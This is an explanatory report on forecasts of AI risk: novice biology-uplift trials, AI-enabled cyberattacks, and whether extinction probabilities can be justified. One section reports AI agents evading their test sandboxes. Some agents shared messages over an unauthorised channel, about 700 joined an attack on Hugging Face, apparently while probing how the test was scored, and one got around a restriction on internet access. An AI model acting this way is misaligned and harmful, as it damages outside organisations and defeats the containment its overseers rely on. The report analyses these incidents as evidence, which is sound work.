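A trial in the summer of 2025 tested more directly whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Earlier laboratory studies had been very small or short. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

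The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' filters against dangerous biology questions were switched off. Participants received no laboratory training except in safety, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

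Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). A group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had forecast the results beforehand. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
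|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. If 27% of the group with language models had succeeded, there would have been about 21 successes instead of four. The evidence that they overestimated AI's uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of success, is much weaker. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, and the forecasters' estimate of 2.3 lies inside that range.

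The superforecasters best predicted how difficult the work was, and the virologists were furthest from the actual success rates. But the virologists predicted the smallest ratio, which was the closest of the three groups' estimates of AI's relative effect, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence that few beginners could do this work in eight weeks, with or without AI.

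Results on smaller steps gave more information. People with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that completions were rare, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for settling whether AI helps.

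### Why the models helped so little

A common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and cannot easily learn from text. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Participants with language models also lost confidence in them over the weeks, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

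But the models also gave bad advice on a task that needed no manual skill. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many had ordered several wrong pieces along with the right ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

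If all 60 had started with correct advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill may have been a failure of the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

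*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor. The low completion rate for the whole sequence is evidence against the argument, particularly as the trial provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

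### How little the risk estimates moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and estimated the risk of a major outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That shift was tiny compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

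This is more reasonable than it may seem, because the estimate covered accidental leaks as well as attacks, and many leaks would involve trained staff who don't need a chatbot. A deliberate attack could come from a state or an experienced scientist, and the trial tested neither. Even a novice who acquired the skills would still need a motive and materials. When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

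The trial measured one step on one route to an epidemic, and the forecasters judged that even a fivefold change in that step would roughly double the total risk. A planner should therefore not treat the trial as a measurement of epidemic risk.

### The missing trial of newer models

By November 2026 nobody had published a randomised laboratory trial using that year's models. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still relied on the mid-2025 result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. They did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection says laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

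The delay has practical causes. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes holding such trials about twice a year to check how to interpret the quicker tests of each model. It also points out that safeguards take months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

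Tests on computers suggest larger effects than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, according to the September review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports this figure from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model.

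These results are compatible with the trial, because a person can write a good plan and fail to carry it out. The internal studies challenge the trial more directly, but outsiders can give them less weight than a published trial until they can examine the methods.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that if the study were repeated in 2026, 7% of people with AI would succeed, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of the 2026 predictions fell between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range for forecasters whose median prediction had just been wrong by a factor of five. Fixing the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found could alone move the result outside that range.

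Other predictions about AI and biology are too vague to score. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran drew on interviews with 21 experts to predict "much better automated labs" within 6 to 18 months, and AI that runs lab work at an expert's level within two to five years. These predictions have dates but no probabilities, and two people could disagree about whether a lab had become much better.

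Governments have acted without waiting for another trial. In autumn 2026 the United States imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire, which cites a report in *Science*. The rules resemble one of the safeguards that the 2025 study assumed. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

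### The 2018 report on malicious use

The best-known early predictions about AI and cyberattack are in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, or by early 2023, and described the attacks to expect if nobody built adequate defences.

Their main argument was economic. An attacker who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people fools few of them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and writes a message to suit them, works better but takes skilled labour. If AI could do the research and writing, an attacker could send a million personal messages. More people could then afford such attacks, and it would become profitable to target victims who had not been worth the trouble before. Brundage and colleagues suggested that attackers might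 no longer need to speak the victim's language.

The predictions were right about how the technology would develop. They included convincing chatbots, imitations of real people's voices and AI that finds flaws in software. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that criminals had obtained €220,000 from a British energy firm by imitating an executive's voice, apparently with AI. But cheap personal messages in any language became widely available only when ChatGPT appeared, three months before the five-year forecast period ended.

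The forecast of more attacks is harder to check because, as Brundage and colleagues observed, a phishing email written by AI may look just like one written by a person. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a recent survey at Black Hat, a security conference, expected such attacks within 12 months. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* now describes the first real cases of misuse as an established fact.

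### Official assessments of the cyber threat

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two assessments that are easier to score because it ties its wording to probability ranges. For example, "almost certain" means at least about 95% and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, but that the most advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The prediction was probably right, but these counts can't prove it, because they would also have risen if attacks had become easier to detect or more common for reasons other than AI.

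In its second assessment, from May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Six months later, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. By its account, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. The attacks came close to the full automation the NCSC had called unlikely, but people were still involved, as it had predicted.

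In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had told them to attack it. Whether this falsifies the NCSC's prediction depends on what counts as an advanced attack and whether a person must have intended it. The assessment was about criminals and hostile states, and these agents belonged to OpenAI. If the break-in counts, and "unlikely" meant 30%, the Brier score is 0.49. If it does not count and nothing similar happens before 2027, the score is 0.09. A planner protecting a network should count it, because the damage does not depend on who intended it.

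### A trend that was too slow

AISI first estimated that AI models' time horizons on cyber tasks doubled about every eight months, and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. By May 2026 the newest models had exceeded both trends.

The revision makes a large difference to planners. If AI systems start with one-hour tasks, they reach eight-hour tasks after two years with a doubling time of eight months, and tasks of more than 34 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months. The eight-month figure was a fair summary of the data when AISI published it, but anyone who planned around it would have expected to have much more time.

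AISI also built a simulated company network and tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on it. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. This was less than a year after the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The comparison is imperfect because nobody was defending the simulated network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The test shows that a model can string many steps together, but not how often this would work against a company with a competent security team.

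It also does not show how much AI helps people who lack the skills. RAND calls this a significant gap in what is known about cyber risk, and has run a randomised trial for AISI with 157 participants to address it. The biology results are a reason for caution, because a novice with a capable model may fail to ask the right questions or notice wrong answers. In computing, however, a novice can hand the whole task to an agent, which participants in the laboratory trial could not do.

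### Agents that left their test environments

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026 and began during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

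Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that, beginning in April, its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. It reported a fourth incident in September. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and that other agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

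Some people described events like these long before they happened. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines unless its designers took special precautions. He reasoned that more computing power helps with almost any goal, so a system could do harm without being given a harmful goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a more ordinary failure, in which a system finds a way to earn a high score without doing the intended task.

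METR's explanation is closer to the 2016 account, which fits the agents' interest in how the test was scored. That interest has little to do with the drives Omohundro predicted, to acquire resources and to resist being switched off. Neither work anticipated that hundreds of agents would cooperate or that the trouble would start in a test meant to measure danger, and neither gave a date. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI system becomes able to hack its way out and survive by itself in early 2027. That date is close, but survival was apparently not the goal of the agents in July.

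Brundage and colleagues left such events out of their 2018 report because they considered only people and organisations that use AI to harm others. They stated this limit and referred readers to research on accidents. The limit made sense for a report on crime and war, but a planner who relied on the report alone would have prepared for hackers using AI and not for incidents during an AI developer's own tests.

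Whether anyone prepared because of the warnings is less clear. The companies ran these tests in closed environments, but security researchers had been isolating dangerous software for decades, so the companies may have done this regardless of conjectures about AI. The isolation failed anyway. Staff had misconfigured Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for that month's attack, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. If the company had taken the conjectures seriously, its preparation would have included monitoring to detect the attack before others reported it.

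The behaviour can now be measured before a release. In September AISI reported on simulations in which models could attack targets outside their assignment. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean newer models are more inclined to break rules, because a more capable model will complete more attacks even if it attempts them no more often. Forecasters would need AISI to report attempts and successes separately.

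### Warnings that have not come true

People remember Omohundro's paper, like Kokotajlo's 2021 story, because its predictions did well. Other security warnings have failed or have yet to come true.

The Black Hat respondents who expected AI attacks within a year appear to have been wrong, though some attacks may have gone unnoticed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model that November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 wrote badly by the standards of later models, so the warning was wrong about that model but more reasonable about its successors. The flood of deepfakes that many people expected in the 2024 elections did not arrive either.

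Several scenarios in the 2018 report have no known real-world counterpart. In one, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister after the robot recognises her. In another, criminals use AI to keep finding new software flaws, infect hundreds of millions of devices and demand €300 from each of tens of millions of victims. Brundage and colleagues warned that the scenarios were illustrations and that some might never become possible, so it would be unfair to count them as failed forecasts. But they do show that a vivid and technically plausible story gives planners little evidence of what will happen within five years.

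There has also been no known mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. Any forecast that one would have happened by now was wrong, but the absence of an attack is consistent with the 2025 study, in which the experts' highest estimate of the risk of an epidemic of that size was 1.5% a year.

The table sets out the main predictions and what became of them by November 2026.

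| Prediction | Date | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with an ordinary goal will break into other machines | 2008 | Developers' agents did so in 2026 | Right about the act, mostly wrong about the motive, no date given |
| AI attacks within 12 months (62% of those surveyed at Black Hat) | About 2017 | No documented case in that time | Too early |
| AI will make personalised deception cheap within five years | 2018 | Tools became widespread at the end of the period | Slightly early |
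| GPT-2 will be misused for spam and fake news | 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Too alarmed |
| AI will almost certainly increase cyberattacks within two years | January 2024 | Attacks rose, AI's share unknown | Probably none |
| AI will match a top virology team only after 2030 | By early 2025 | o3 did so by April 2025 | Too slow by five years or more |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027 | May 2025 | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Too slow, if the case counts |
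| 27% of novices with AI will complete the laboratory tasks | 2025 | 5.2% did | Too high |
| Length of cyber tasks doubles every eight months | 2025 | Revised to 4.7 months, then exceeded | Too slow |
| 0.3% chance of a major man-made outbreak in 2028 | 2025 | Open | Unknown, and one year cannot settle it |

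## Can a probability be put on an AI catastrophe?

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. People who follow the subject call such an estimate a "p(doom)". With a world population of eight billion, 3% means 240 million expected deaths and 0.38% means about 30 million, so either figure would matter a great deal to a planner who had reason to believe it.

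In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify to those who lose by the restriction. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask how they knew before doing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could answer that question by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record of judgement, and that none of these is available for AI extinction. They still accept extinction forecasts as academic work and as a possible help to companies, and they think governments can use forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record.

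### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Using different data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those questions. They grant that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction from any cause, not only AI, would take events that have been very improbable or have never happened.

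A study from spring 2023 shows how much the estimated probability depends on the choice of past cases. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

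The sceptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came. Both are reasonable readings of the past, and we can't determine from past events which one fits AI.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some models predict when AI will match the computing capacity of the human brain, but even if we knew the correct date, we would not know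 whether people would stay in control.

A forecaster can still split the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose it requires that someone builds AI that is powerful enough, the AI acquires harmful aims, the safeguards fail, the AI can overpower people, and nobody stops it in time. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 3%. If each has a 33% chance, it is 0.4%. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters could come from a fairly modest disagreement repeated at each step. Chances of 80% per step give 33%, while chances of 20% give 0.03%, about a thousand times less.

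Engineers use a similar method, fault trees, to estimate the chance that a reactor will fail, but they have failure rates for the pumps and valves. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* includes fault trees among the available techniques, each with benefits and limitations. For AI, splitting up the problem helps people see where they disagree, but each of the five numbers is still a judgement.

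### How far the judgements differ

The tournament's medians don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. The table gives the range of estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor report for extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The range is even wider for shorter periods. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The forecasters' written explanations do little to settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models in them and a lot of ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

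Some of the tournament's results suggest that forecasters' estimates partly reflect their temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This could also be because all three risks depend on how well governments cope with emergencies, and people have different views about that.

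Wording also affected the public's estimates of extinction risk, which fell about a millionfold when the institute asked a sample of the public for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute thinks the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less because they were more used to the subject or to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredfold drop would turn 3% into 0.03%.

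Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that arguments changed few minds in the tournament because people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

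Taking the median forecast would help if people's errors were independent, but Narayanan and Kapoor think most forecasters may share the same biases. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly critical of surveys that report researchers' numbers without the reasoning. The best known is by AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* gives medians of 5% or 10% for three versions of a question about extinction, asked in 2023.

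Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates may be far too high. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI. Leaving out those reasons is not a sound way to judge whether an estimate is accurate, though it may be fair in a debate about restrictions. They also say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because of their record. On the tournament questions that have since been resolved, the two groups did about equally well and accuracy was unrelated to views on long-term risk, which weakens this argument.

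### Why a track record cannot settle it

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust through a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for rare events. Forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G does the same, except that she never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and someone relying on G could overestimate the probability of a rare disaster ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G.

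They use two scores, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 on the logarithmic score, and worse ones score further below it. F and G differ only on questions where the true probability $p$ is below G's floor, $\varepsilon = 0.01$. F's average lead per question, counting all questions, is

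$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right]dp\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=0.000025$$

The expression in brackets is F's expected lead on a question with true probability $p$. It is small because G's forecasts on these questions are off by at most one percentage point, and they make up only 1% of all questions.

Luck easily hides a lead this small. Even F's score varies from question to question with a variance of 0.25. If F and G answer different sets of questions, as in the essay, the variances add up, and the number of questions needed is

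$$N\approx\frac{1.645^2\times(0.25+0.25)}{0.000025^2}\approx 2.2\text{ billion}$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor put the figure at around a hundred million, which is about 20 times too low. Their footnote drops the constants and keeps only the power of $\varepsilon$, and it gives a variance of about 0.1 for both scores. The actual variances are 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.04 for the Brier score. The correction strengthens their argument for the set-up they chose.

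However, the set-up is unfavourable to the forecasters. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, so most of the luck cancels.

| Questions needed | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 2.2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier score | 1.9 trillion | 80,000 |

Asking both forecasters the same questions cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of about 20,000 for the logarithmic score and more than 20 million for the Brier score. That is still far more questions than any real forecaster has answered. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and someone answering ten a day would need 30 years to reach 110,000. Only about 1,100 of those would concern events with true probabilities below 1%, and only five or six of these events would happen. Real forecasters also make mistakes on ordinary questions, which would make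 the difference between the two even harder to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a habit of overestimating rare events "simply empirically undetectable". The test needs 110,000 questions only because most of them are about events that aren't rare. If F and G both answered only questions with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough, and a research group could plausibly collect that many. The employee of the Forecasting Research Institute who discussed the wording effect also said that a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way. A test limited to rare events could show who is good at forecasting rare bank failures or earthquakes. We would learn much less from it about forecasts of AI extinction, because there is no reference class of similar events from which to estimate the probability or judge a forecaster's record.

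They also argue that scoring encourages high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster might play safe by choosing a number near the top of her range. The penalty evidently did not deter everyone, since Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of the tournament's 163 forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

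But the score rewards a forecaster for reporting the average of her range, as the essay acknowledges in another footnote. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, she should report 1%, which is also the right number for cost-benefit analysis. The average can be well above the value she considers most typical without being an overestimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the tournament's other method, rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, has worked on other questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But they worry that, with so little evidence about AI extinction, future forecasters will simply start from the published medians. Estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting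 tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find.

### What the numbers are still good for

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people make claims about how likely an AI catastrophe is whether or not they use numbers, and that words hide how much they disagree. "Unlikely" could mean 20% to one official and one in a million to another. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", without saying what probability they count as negligible.

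They answer that people misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which astonished experts. But this example also supports the defenders, because nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had said only that she was an optimist.

People who put a number on the risk must also be consistent about what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and she would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must rise to 29.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

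The institute asked its sceptics and worried participants to find questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Clear forecasts therefore made the disagreement easier to describe but did little to resolve it.

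Describing the disagreement is useful in itself, because it shows that the two groups differed mostly about how soon the danger would come. Their estimates of 0.12% and 20% alone don't show this. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Over a thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the worried group at 40%.

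A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a different objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the essay can conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". This is a good objection, because both conclusions are forecasts about AI catastrophe, and the essay gives even less support for them than the tournament's participants gave for theirs. The reader agrees that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asks whether they should also help if it is high.

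Another common reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. A government that refuses to pay for a safeguard is acting as if the risk it would remove is too small to justify the cost. This is partly true, but the refusal implies at most that the government puts the risk below some threshold. The government might also refuse because it doubts the safeguard would work or thinks it violates someone's rights.

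### Which replies answer the demand for public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor base their demand for justification on the liberal-democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Using numbers to make disagreement clearer does not meet this demand, because an estimate can be precise, consistent and open to revision and still rest on assumptions that a reasonable person rejects. Clear forecasts help only indirectly, by identifying events that people who disagree about the risk would all accept as evidence of danger. A government could more easily justify a restriction by pointing to such an event than by citing someone's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe.

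Even if every decision implies a probability, as crossing a road implies some estimate of the danger, acting on an estimate does not give anyone the right to impose it on others.

A stronger objection is that if reasonable people can reject a high estimate of the risk, they can also reject a low one. A government that leaves AI developers alone exposes the public to whatever the risk really is. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restricting people is different from failing to protect them, and that only restriction needs a special justification. Many liberals would agree, but governments also exist partly to protect people from what others do. Better forecasts would not settle this part of the argument, which is about politics.

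Another comment beneath the essay points out that governments have to know how much a measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Even a justified probability of catastrophe would not be enough to work that out. The reduction is easy to define for asteroids, because we can ask what would happen if nobody did anything. AI has no such baseline, because all the risk comes from human activity and companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons.

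The commenter's conclusion that probabilities are useless here seems too strong. Conditional forecasts still rest on judgement, but they can supply the comparison. For example, the biology experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed safeguards.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn agrees that a single probability describes AI catastrophe poorly, but he would use more numbers rather than abandon them. He takes them from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that separates ignorance from evidence against a claim. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. In his example of a die with one visible star, two visible blanks and three hidden faces, the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

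He writes the evidence as a triplet, [for, against, unknown], whose parts add up to one. For the die, it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. If $C$ is the evidence for catastrophe and $N$ the evidence against it, he calculates the probability as

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

The unknown part does not appear in this formula, so very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. Lohn shows this with the 25% that the worried group gave at the start of the 2023 study. (He describes it as a chance of extinction, but it also covered collapse without recovery.)

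| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The first triplet describes an expert who has all the relevant information and thinks catastrophe will probably not happen. The second describes one who knows almost nothing but has slightly more evidence against catastrophe than for it. If both say "25%", a planner cannot tell them apart, although more research would be a much better investment in the second case.

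In the second case, the 25% figure also depends almost entirely on an assumption. Lohn's formula is right only if the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the tiny amount available. If we instead split the unknown part evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability is 49.9%.

The triplets can also change what a disagreement seems to be about. In the 2023 study, the sceptics started at 0.1% and the worried group at 25%. Lohn points out that the two groups could have had the same Belief, since a triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. People with these views would disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe, not the case for it. Nobody had asked the participants about this, but from what they said, Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed on both.

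Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand, because a minister could tell the public what is known and what isn't. They would still be personal judgements, and he warns that they might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them.

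A high Plausibility also cannot by itself show that AI deserves more attention than another threat, because any disaster that nobody has studied gets a Plausibility near 1. Lohn thinks alarmingly high values might lead to more aggressive policy, but this would be a mistake if they were high only because nobody had looked for evidence against the danger.

### Combining experts who contradict each other

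Planners usually have several experts to listen to, and evidence theory includes rules for combining them. Lohn introduces the problem with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If a witness is unreliable, her statement tells us nothing either way, so the remaining 20% or 25% counts as ignorance and not as evidence of innocence. There are four possibilities:

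| Who is reliable | Calculation | Weight | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 × 0.75 | 0.60 | Impossible |
| Only Mrs Peacock | 0.80 × 0.25 | 0.20 | Mustard |
| Only Miss Scarlett | 0.20 × 0.75 | 0.15 | Plum |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.25 | 0.05 | Unknown |

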